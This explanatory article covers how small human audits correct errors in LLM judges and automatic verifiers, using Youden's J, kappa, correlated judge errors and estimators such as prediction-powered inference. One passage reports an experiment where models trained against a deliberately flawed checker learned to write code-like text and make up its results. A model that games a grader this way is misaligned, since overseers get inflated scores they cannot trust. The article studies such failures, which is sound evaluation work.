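# How small human audits and independent verifiers calibrate automatically generated feedback

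## What are automatic feedback, audits and verifiers?

Automatic feedback is any grade, preference, critique or reward that a model or a program produces without a person looking at the item. Developers of language models use it because their systems write more text and code than people can read. They use the grades to measure a model, by counting how many of its answers pass, or to train it, by using the grades as rewards so that it produces more of what scored well. Some of the grades are wrong, and people cannot tell how many from the grades alone. To find out, they audit the grades by checking a small number of the same items with a method they trust more. How much a few audits can establish about a very large set of grades depends partly on statistics and partly on what exactly each check examines.

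### Where the grades come from

A *judge* is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of a model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) distinguishes two common arrangements. The judge either grades each response separately against a rubric or an answer key, or receives several responses together and picks the best. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used the second arrangement in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They took pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, and had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, choose between the same replies. A model's win rate was the share of pairs it won. For all six models, the judge's win rate differed noticeably from the users'.

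A reward model does a similar job but outputs only a score. It is a network that developers train, usually on human comparisons, to score each answer. A cutoff turns that score into a pass or a fail. Judges and reward models both cost little enough to run on every answer, but their errors tend to be biased in one direction, and nobody knows by how much until someone compares their grades with better ones.

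An *audit* is a check of one item by a trusted but costly source, usually a person. It produces a *gold label*, which is treated as correct unless there is reason to doubt the reviewers. The *audited sample* is the set of items with gold labels, and the *target population* is the full set of items we want to draw conclusions about.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a human audit of automated tests. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real programming problems from open-source projects, on which automated tests decide whether a code change passes. METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects whether they would accept changes that had passed, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written the code. Because reviewers are not perfectly consistent, METR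 also scaled its results by how the maintainers judged the "golden" patches, the human-written fixes that come with the benchmark. According to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, there were 296 AI-written changes, and maintainers would reject about half of those that passed.

That half can include code that works, because a maintainer may refuse a working change for other reasons, such as being badly written. The gold label here records whether the project would accept the change. Anyone who only wants to know whether the bug is gone needs a different audit.

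An *executable verifier* is a program that tests an output directly. A simple example is the answer matcher in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), which extracts the model's final answer from a marked box and returns 1 if it equals the reference answer as a number or a fraction, and 0 otherwise. Other verifiers run a program against unit tests, which are small checks with a known expected result, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean.

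A verifier takes few resources to run and is exact about what it tests, but that may be narrower than what its user cares about. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the example of a program that compares text and so may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. It also notes that Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the problem someone had in mind. The tests in METR's study had the same limitation, since they checked behaviour while the maintainers looked at the whole change.

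### Sensitivity, specificity and J

Suppose a model has answered 10,000 questions and 5,000 of the answers are correct. Nobody knows how many are correct, and the goal is to find out. A judge grades all 10,000 answers. It can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one (an *accepted error*).

*Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The example here uses a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which Lee and colleagues chose for their simulations as a realistic case of a judge whose two rates differ.

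| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Wrong answers | 1,500 | 3,500 | 5,000 |
| All answers | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The judge passes 6,000 answers, for a measured accuracy of 60%, but the true accuracy is 50%. It rejects 500 correct answers and passes 1,500 wrong ones, so its count is 1,000 too high.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated along the rows of the table and are easily confused with the rates in its columns. Of the 6,000 answers that passed, 1,500 (25%) are wrong, whereas the judge passes 30% of wrong answers. The 25% depends on how good the model is as well as on the judge. If the model had got 9,000 answers right, the same judge would have passed 8,100 correct answers and 300 wrong ones, so under 4% of the passes would be wrong. METR's maintainers reviewed only changes that had passed the tests, so their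 verdicts fill in only the first column. Someone would have to review rejected changes too to learn the sensitivity or specificity of those tests.

*Youden's J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6. Fiedler credits the index to Peirce in 1884 and Youden in 1950. A judge that is always right has a J of 1. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0 and its verdicts carry no information. A negative J means that the judge passes a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones.

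The reason for combining the rates in this way shows up in the pass rate. Write $\theta$ for the true share of correct answers, $q_1$ for sensitivity and $q_0$ for specificity. The expected pass rate $p$ is then

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta) = (1-q_0) + J\theta.$$

With the numbers above, $p = 0.3 + 0.6\,\theta$. J is the slope of the line relating real quality to reported quality. If one model gets 50% of its answers right and another gets 60%, this judge passes 60% and 66% of them, so the ten-point gap shrinks to six points. At J = 0 the line is flat, and a model that is always wrong gets the same pass rate as one that is always right.

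The J of real judges varies a good deal. Fiedler had two judges grade two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. In mathematics, J ran from 0.40 to 0.67. In biology, one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, with a margin of error that included zero. By that standard, the judge in the example, with a J of 0.6, is fairly good. The biology result also means that J depends on the material being graded as well as on the judge.

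A rule-based answer checker can be more accurate than a language model. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker, compared with 16.2% and 33.6% for a language model. If these are shares of the correct and of the wrong answers, as in the survey's definition of error rates, then J (one minus the sum of the two rates) is about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the model. Mathematics with a short final answer is close to the best case for a rule-based checker, so these results don't show how the two would compare on essays.

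### Why more judging does not help

Grading more answers gives a more precise estimate of how often the judge passes an answer, but that can differ from how often the answers are correct. If the 10,000 answers are a random sample of what the model would produce, the 60% pass rate has a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point either way. With a million answers, the margin would shrink to about a tenth of a point, still around 60%. Running the same judge again on the same answers reduces only the part of its error that changes from run to run.

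Lee and colleagues simulated this same judge grading 1,000 answers at a time, with 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. In each repetition they computed a 95% interval around the raw pass rate, and at most levels this interval almost never contained the true accuracy.

Subtracting ten points from every score would not fix the problem, because the judge's error varies with the model's true accuracy. The score is ten points too high when the true accuracy is 50%, correct at 75%, and too low above that, so a model that gets 90% right receives 84%. This happens because the judge accepts some wrong answers, which weak models produce more often, and rejects some correct ones, which strong models produce more often.

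Suppose people check 200 of the 10,000 answers, drawn at random. On average they would find 100 correct answers, of which the judge passed 90, and 100 wrong ones, of which it passed 30. An estimate of the share of correct answers from these 200 gold labels alone, ignoring the judge, would centre on the right value, 50%, with a margin of about seven points either way. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes the same choice in science generally, where machine-learning predictions are plentiful and careful measurements are scarce. Researchers can treat the predictions as measurements, which takes little effort but can give invalid conclusions, or use only the measurements, which is valid but wastes most of the data. The 200 audits also provide information about the other 9,800 answers, because each audit records what the judge did on an answer whose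 true status is known.

### Measuring a model and training one

Suppose the same judge grades a model that gets 7,500 of 10,000 answers right. It rejects 750 correct answers and passes 750 wrong ones. Measured accuracy depends only on the total number passed, so these errors, which happen to be equal in number, cancel and the judge reports the true figure of 75%. If the same verdicts are used as rewards, 1,500 of them are wrong. Each one pushes the model towards or away from a particular kind of answer, so in training it matters a great deal which answers get the wrong grade.

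Training can still work when grading errors are random. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a common training method under random grading errors and found that the outcome depends on the sign of J. The model improves if J is positive, though more slowly than with clean grades, drifts if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. Their experiments on programming tasks showed the same boundary. So a judge with a J of 0.6 and random errors could still be used to train a model, even if its measurement of that model was ten points off. This conclusion is somewhat idealised, and Gupta and Joshi note that random errors also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

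Errors that follow a pattern are much worse, because a model can learn the pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such a flaw in a checker for arithmetic problems, making it accept any output that contained a certain word. When the word was "python", the models began writing code-like text and making up its result, and their true accuracy fell to nearly zero. Accuracy could collapse this way even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. A flaw that affects one answer in a thousand changes a measured score by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but during training the model can learn to trigger it often. The experiments used small models, a single arithmetic task and artificial flaws, so they show that this can happen, not how often it does.

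### Where the methods come from

The statistical problem is much older than language models. In 1938 Jerzy Neyman developed what statisticians now call two-phase or double sampling, which takes a cheap measurement on a large sample and an expensive one on a small part of it. *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations* lists this as his last contribution to survey sampling. Research on misclassified data led to a similar design. As Evans, Guttman and colleagues recount, Bross showed in 1954 that correcting a count from a fallible classifier requires both its error rates, and Tenenbein proposed in 1970 to estimate them by also sending part of the sample to an infallible classifier. Medicine has the same problem with screening tests. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate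 of the share of people with a disease, and gave the adjustment. Language-model judges came into wide use from 2023, after the benchmark MT-Bench and G-Eval, a method for grading text with a language model. Prediction-powered inference appeared the same year, and Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that its estimate of an average is the "difference estimator" of survey sampling. Lee and colleagues then applied the screening-test correction to judges. In 2026 Fiedler still found it common to report a judge's raw score with neither a correction nor a margin of error.

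## What does agreement between two checkers show?

The simplest way to use a human audit is to count how often the judge gave the same verdict as the auditors. A high agreement rate doesn't by itself justify trusting the judge on the unaudited answers, because two checkers can agree often when most answers are correct or when they make the same mistakes. Many evaluations still report this rate and treat a high one as a reason to trust the judge.

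### Percent agreement and kappa

*Percent agreement* is the share of items on which two checkers give the same verdict. In the running example, the judge agrees with the gold labels on the 4,500 correct answers it passes and the 3,500 wrong answers it rejects. That is 8,000 out of 10,000, or 0.80.

Some of this would happen by luck. Half of the answers are correct and the judge passes 60% of them, so a judge that passed 60% at random would still agree with the gold labels half the time (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50). *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

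$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, the same as J. Kappa and J are always equal when exactly half of the answers are correct.

If the same judge grades a model that gets 95% of its answers right, it passes 8,550 of the 9,500 correct answers and rejects 350 of the 500 wrong ones, so agreement rises to 0.89. But chance alone would give agreement of 0.83, so kappa falls to 0.34. J stays at 0.60 because it uses the judge's error rates on correct and wrong answers separately.

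| | Agreement | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example judge, 50% of answers correct | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Example judge, 95% of answers correct | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Judge that passes everything, 95% correct | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The judge that passes everything has the highest percent agreement, but its kappa is zero. Yet the example judge's kappa also nearly halves, even though its error rates haven't changed. A team that required a kappa of 0.6 would accept or reject this judge depending on how good the evaluated model was.

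### Choosing a judge by J

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that, for this reason, teams should choose judges by J. They recommend reporting it as balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals (J + 1) / 2 and is easier to read. The example judge has a balanced accuracy of 0.80 whatever share of the answers is correct. They also object that kappa was designed to measure whether two raters are consistent, while a judge should be evaluated on whether it is right.

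One of their cases compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has higher percent agreement (0.90 against 0.85) and, on these counts, higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38), but A has higher J (0.61 against 0.49). Collot and colleagues prefer A because J is the fraction of a true difference between two models that remains in the judge's scores.

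It is less clear that A would detect a small difference between two models sooner, because its many false alarms also make its scores noisier. On these counts, either judge would distinguish such a difference from sampling noise about equally well. A's raw total is also further from the correct count of 83, since A flags 196 responses and B flags 116.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 cases in which a team picks one of three judges to rank five models. In 75% of cases, balanced accuracy led the team to the judge that ranked the models best, compared with 68% for percent agreement. The simulated judges had every possible combination of error rates, including some worse than guessing, so the gap may be smaller among judges a team would seriously consider.

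Estimating J also requires auditing enough correct and wrong answers. If 95% of the answers are correct, a random audit of 200 contains only about ten wrong ones, and specificity is estimated from only those ten.

### What a second checker adds

Gold labels are expensive, so teams often compare judges with each other instead. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes a test in which four judge models graded the same 300 conversations. The researchers kept the cheapest judge, whose average agreement with the other three was within half a percentage point of the highest. Such a test shows how much the results depend on which of the four judges is used. Agreement is weaker evidence that the verdicts are right if the judges often make the same mistakes.

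Suppose two checkers grade the 10,000 answers, half of them correct, and each is wrong on 10% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Their errors are *independent* if, among answers of either kind, a mistake by one checker makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Independence can fail because two models learned from similar data, or because a reviewer saw the judge's verdict before deciding. If $e$ is the error rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors, the chance that both are wrong about an answer is

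$$e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e).$$

Suppose two checkers are each wrong on 10% of items. The chance that both are wrong on the same item is 1% if their errors are independent, 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 10% if they make exactly the same errors.

| Errors | Correct answers both pass | Wrong answers both pass | Share correct when both pass | How often the checkers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
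| Independent | 4,050 | 50 | 98.8% | 82% |
| Correlated at 0.5 | 4,275 | 275 | 94.0% | 91% |
| Identical | 4,500 | 500 | 90.0% | 100% |

One checker alone would give 90%, so a second checker that makes identical errors adds nothing, even though the two always agree. When each checker's accuracy is fixed, more agreement means more shared errors, so the second verdict provides less evidence.

### How often language models share mistakes

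Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models picked the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models in their data, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, it was 42% compared with 13%. The overlap was higher between models from the same company, and between accurate models even when they came from different companies. Some of the overlap may come from the questions, since a well-written wrong option can mislead any model.

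These shared mistakes affect grading. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. Weaker models got too much credit, because a wrong answer counted as correct if it matched a mistake in the key. Stronger models got too little, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias when the judge graded written answers without a key. They measured the similarity of two models with a statistic built like kappa, but its chance term is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. For two checkers that are each 90% accurate, that expected agreement is 82%, as in the table above. The statistic also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the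 probability each model gave to each option.

All nine of their judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. The bias therefore remains even when no model grades its own answers.

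Newer judges are more accurate, but they don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. The judges were right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single judge. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about 98% of the time.

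The same researchers also tested ten weaker judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. Here the average correlation was only 0.21, but it adds up over many judges. The number of independent judges whose average vote would be equally precise is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

which is about 3.5 for these ten. A test that counts all ten votes as separate evidence will therefore be overconfident. In one category of questions, 28% of the simulated comparisons found a significant difference only when the test made this mistake.

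Mixing different kinds of judge helps somewhat. The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open models to a group of six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5%. The three leading models on their own were still more accurate, at 93.3%, because the added judges were much less accurate.

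Errors in the gold labels can make judges' errors look more correlated than they are. If a label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right is marked wrong, so the judges appear to make the same mistake. Suppose two judges are each 97% accurate with independent errors, and 5% of the labels are wrong. Against those labels, both would appear about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.59. These figures are close to what Hossain and colleagues found for the leading models, so bad labels could account for part of the result. When they flipped up to 10% of the labels at random for the ten weaker judges, the correlation hardly changed, but label errors matter much more when the judges make few errors of their own.

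*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different, cheaper kind of judge, but it too leaves the cause open. Shared training could explain the repeated errors, but so could disagreement among the human raters or the raters' unwritten conventions.

### How agreement varies within one task

An overall agreement figure can also hide large differences between the parts of a task. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), three judges scored the output of 32 models on 100 tasks. They ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.99), but their scores for individual outputs correlated at only 0.72. Averaging over many outputs removes errors that differ from one output to the next but not a preference that all three judges share, so the near-perfect agreement on rankings is weak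 evidence that the rankings are right.

Agreement can vary just as much between questions on a rubric. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with three experts on 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The paper measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements on a rating scale more than small ones. Across 21 dimensions, the kappa between the model and the experts ranged from 0.17 to 0.86.

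The experts' agreement with each other varied slightly more, from 0.11 to 0.84, and tended to be low on the same dimensions. They agreed well on whether the supporter had given practical advice (0.77), which is visible in the text, but poorly on whether a response communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29). A low kappa between a judge and a person may therefore mean that the question is unclear, so a useful comparison needs at least two people answering it. The median kappa was 0.60 between the model and the experts and 0.58 between experts, but this comparison slightly favours the model because Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's.

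A judge can also be much better at recognising good work than bad. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, studied feedback that language models wrote on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and about 7.5% of it was invalid. Fourteen models then acted as judges. Most passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

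A judge with those rates would agree with the experts 91% of the time but have a J of only 0.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, with a sensitivity of 83.8% and a specificity of 53.5%, which give a J of 0.37. It caught the most bad feedback, but someone choosing by percent agreement would reject it because it would agree with the experts only about 82% of the time.

A majority of the fourteen judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because a majority vote cannot catch an error that most of the judges make. Jain and colleagues instead rejected any feedback that at least four judges had rejected. This rule rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback, but they needed human labels to choose the threshold of four.

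### Agreement as a reason to replace people

People disagree with each other, so it's unfair to expect an automated judge to match any one of them perfectly. The usual argument for replacing people with such a judge is that it agrees with them as well as they agree with each other. The 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench reported an early and influential result of this kind. According to *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), the MT-Bench paper showed that GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus more often than an individual human rater did.

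Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this argument into a formal test. It works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels them too.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and scores, for each item, how well that person and the model each match the remaining people.
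3. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the model's share exceeds the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
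5. The researcher repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items the model matches the other experts better on 15, the expert set aside does so on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the shares are 0.80 for the model and 0.85 for the expert. With an allowance of 0.2, the model wins even though the expert did better more often. With an allowance of 0.1, the model would not win on the same results. Passing therefore means that the model is good enough given its price, and the allowance sets how much worse than the expert it may be.

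Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt, but results varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. With plain prompts, no model passed on data from MT-Bench, where the case for GPT-4 had first seemed strong. This may be partly because those items had only about two human labels each, so setting one person aside often left only one other opinion for comparison.

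*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the test, does not need the same people to label every item. It takes small panels of human labels, replaces one label in each with the model's, and checks that agreement within the panels does not fall by more than a set margin. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of the combinations tested, or 47% when each used its best prompt. A team that tries several prompts on the same items and keeps whichever one passes is also more likely to pass by chance.

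These tests are clearly better than an arbitrary cutoff for kappa, and they suit the choice between hiring another annotator and using a model. But they treat the labels that people share as the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always predicts the majority label gets a perfect score, so a model that copies the majority's mistakes would pass.

A pass also doesn't show how far off the judge's scores will be, or in which direction. A second judge might have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, the reverse of the judge in the running example. When half of the answers are correct, both judges have an agreement of 0.80, a kappa of 0.60 and a J of 0.60, so any threshold on these measures would accept both or neither. Yet the original judge marks 60% of the answers as correct, and the reversed one marks 40%.

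The bias can also change after the test. Even when its error rates stay the same, the original judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. Those rates can also differ between models, as they did for Fiedler's judges in biology.

Jane Paik Kim's *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of checking agreement once and then relying on the judge alone. Kim points out that high agreement does not prove that judges and people are rating the same quality, that agreement varies between kinds of item, and that few studies justify the number of items they check. She proposes keeping the human ratings in the final calculation and using the judge's grades to make the result more precise. This need not require more labelling, provided the labelled items are a random sample of those being measured. The 50 to 100 labels that a team collects to decide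 whether a judge passes can also show how far the judge's average score is from the human average.

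## How do a few audits correct a large automatic score?

In the running example, the judge passes 60% of 10,000 answers and people check 200 of them. Assume for now that those 200 are a random sample and that the gold labels are right. In an average sample, the judge passes 90 of the 100 correct answers and 30 of the 100 wrong ones. Several methods use these counts to turn the 60% into an estimate of the true share of correct answers. They all give 50% on this average sample, but real samples vary by chance, and that variation affects some methods much more than others.

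### Working backwards from the pass rate

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening, starts from the earlier equation for the pass rate, $p = (1-q_0) + J\theta$. That equation follows from the law of total probability, because every answer that passes is either correct or wrong. The judge's grades give $p$, and the audits give estimates of the sensitivity $q_1$ and the specificity $q_0$, and so of J. Only the true share $\theta$ is unknown, and solving for it gives

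$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{J}.$$

In the example, the corrected score is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50. The numerator subtracts the 30% pass rate that this judge would give a model that was always wrong. Dividing by J then stretches the compressed scale back to its full range, so a pass rate of 66% becomes a corrected score of 60%.

The formula fails when J is zero, and it can give impossible results when the estimates are slightly off. If the judge passed 28% of a weak model's answers, but the audits suggested it passes 30% of wrong ones, the corrected accuracy would be about −3%. Lee and colleagues replace such values with 0.

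Dividing one estimate by another also introduces a small bias. Under Lee and colleagues' approximation, this bias is about −0.2 percentage points in the running example, compared with +10 points for the raw score. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, about 30 audits are enough to make the corrected score less biased than the raw one, and a better judge needs fewer. The method's main weakness is how much its result varies between audited samples.

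### Adding the average error

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) does not need the sensitivity or the specificity. It measures how far the judge was off, on average, on the audited answers, and adds that to the judge's overall score. Count a pass or a correct answer as 1 and a rejection or a wrong answer as 0. Let $p_a$ be the judge's pass rate on the audited answers and $y_a$ the share of them that are correct according to the gold labels. Then

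$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = p + (y_a - p_a).$$

In the average sample, the judge passed 120 of the 200 answers, and 100 of the 200 were correct, so the average error is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10. The corrected score is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over many possible samples, however bad the judge is. The reason is easier to see if the terms are reordered as $y_a + (p - p_a)$. People chose the audited answers at random, so the judge's pass rate on them is, on average, the same as on the rest. The difference in brackets therefore averages zero, which leaves $y_a$, the share of correct answers in a random sample.

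If the judge passes every answer, $p$ and $p_a$ are both 1, and the estimate is the share correct among the 200 gold labels. If the judge instead tosses a coin for each answer, the estimate is still right on average but less precise than the gold labels alone, because the coin tosses add noise.

Angelopoulos and colleagues, who introduced PPI, measure this noise with the *standard error*, which is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. For PPI with $n$ audited answers and $N$ others,

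$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the judge's errors}}{n} + \frac{\text{variance of the judge's verdicts}}{N}}.$$

The judge is wrong on 20% of the answers and its average error is 0.10 in size, so the variance of its errors is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. The variance of its verdicts is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. Dividing the first variance by the 200 audited answers and the second by the 9,800 others gives 0.00095 and 0.000024. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 0.031, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from the audits. The gold labels alone have a variance of 0.25, which gives a standard error of 0.035.

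PPI improves on the gold labels alone only when the judge's errors vary less than the labels do. If the model gets 95% of its answers right, the labels have a variance of only 0.0475, but the same judge is still wrong on 11% of answers and its errors have a variance of about 0.104. The standard error is then 0.023 with PPI and 0.015 with the labels alone, so the team would do better to use the labels alone.

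### Giving the judge a weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, dealt with this problem by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight, λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = y_a + \lambda\,(p - p_a)$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 gives the gold labels alone. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, because the difference in brackets still averages zero. The team can therefore choose the weight that makes the estimate most precise:

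$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{gold label},\ \text{verdict})}{(1+n/N)\,\operatorname{Var}(\text{verdict})}$$

The covariance measures how much gold labels and verdicts rise and fall together. In the example, it is 0.15 and the variance of the verdicts is 0.24, so their ratio is 0.625. A small adjustment for having only 9,800 unaudited answers lowers the weight to 0.61.

By a derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the ratio is how much more likely an answer is to be correct if the judge passes it than if the judge rejects it. Here, 75% of passed answers and 12.5% of rejected answers are correct, a difference of 62.5 percentage points. Ordinary PPI treats the difference as 100 points.

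If the judge's verdicts have no covariance with the gold labels, the weight is zero and the estimate uses only the gold labels. If the judge passes wrong answers more often than correct ones, the weight is negative, and the method still gets some information from the verdicts by counting a pass as evidence that the answer is wrong.

In practice the team has to estimate the weight from the same 200 audits. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic prove that, in large samples, the result is never less precise than the labels alone or ordinary PPI. In their simulations, with 10,000 predictions and three levels of prediction error, it was essentially never worse than either. At the middle level, the predictions' errors varied as much as the quantity being measured, so ordinary PPI gained nothing over the labels, while a weight of about one half cuts the variance roughly in half. The guarantee is less reassuring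 with only a few dozen audits, because the estimated weight can be far from the best value.

### Known audit probabilities

Statisticians who work on missing data have a more general version of these methods. From their point of view, the gold label is missing for every answer that nobody audited. Kim proposes using their *doubly robust* estimator for language-model judges. For an average it has the form

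$$\hat\theta_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m_i + \frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - m_i)\right],$$

where $N$ now counts all the answers, including the audited ones. Here $m_i$ is a prediction of the gold label $y_i$, $\pi_i$ is the probability that people audit answer $i$, and $\delta_i$ is 1 if they did audit it and 0 otherwise. Every answer contributes its prediction. An audited answer also contributes the error in that prediction, scaled up to stand for the similar answers that nobody checked.

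In the running example, each answer has a 2% chance of an audit, so each error found counts 50 times. The judge's verdict serves as the prediction. In the average sample, people find 30 wrong answers that the judge passed and 10 correct ones that it rejected, so the judge passed 20 too many. Multiplied by 50, that is 1,000 too many, and subtracting them from the judge's total leaves 5,000 correct answers out of 10,000. PPI is therefore the special case in which every answer has the same chance of an audit and the verdict is the prediction.

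A better prediction gives a more precise estimate. One way to improve the prediction is to replace each pass with 0.75, the share of passed items that are correct, and each rejection with 0.125, the share of rejected items that are correct. The estimate is then 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.50. Chen and colleagues show that, for pass/fail verdicts in large samples, this method is equivalent to PPI++ with the best weight.

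The estimator is called "doubly robust" because it works if either the prediction model or the probabilities of observing a label are correct. In most missing-data problems, researchers are unsure of both. In an audit, the team sets the probabilities itself, so, as Kim points out, the result is valid even if the predictions are poor. The team can also set different probabilities for different answers, to audit some kinds more heavily than others.

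### When the judge has already seen the audits

The unbiasedness argument assumes that the team stopped changing the judge before the audit. But teams often collect gold labels, adjust the judge's prompt or train it until it agrees with them, and then use the same labels to measure its error. The judge then makes fewer errors on the audited answers than on the others, so the correction is too small. In the extreme case, a judge that had memorised the 200 labels would show no error on them, and PPI would return its uncorrected pass rate.

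A simple solution is to tune the judge on 100 of the labels and measure its error on the other 100, but this leaves only half of the audits for the correction. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose a way to use all of them. With 200 audits and ten groups, it works as follows:

1. The team divides the audited answers into ten groups of 20.
2. It trains ten versions of the judge, each on 180 labels, leaving out a different group each time.
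3. All ten versions grade the unaudited answers, and the team averages their scores.
4. Each version also grades the 20 answers left out of its training, and the team uses the errors on those to correct the average.

Every audit then measures the error of a judge that had no access to its label, so the estimate of an average remains unbiased. Zrnic and Candès used this method to estimate how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015, using satellite images and 319 to 957 labels from field visits. The confidence intervals were narrower than those from splitting the labels or using the labels alone, and they varied less from one random division of the data to another.

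This works for automatic training, which a program can repeat ten times. It is much harder when a person has rewritten the prompt after reading the judge's mistakes, because that person would have to write ten prompts, each without remembering the answers left out. In that case, a fresh set of audits is safer.

### Comparing the standard errors

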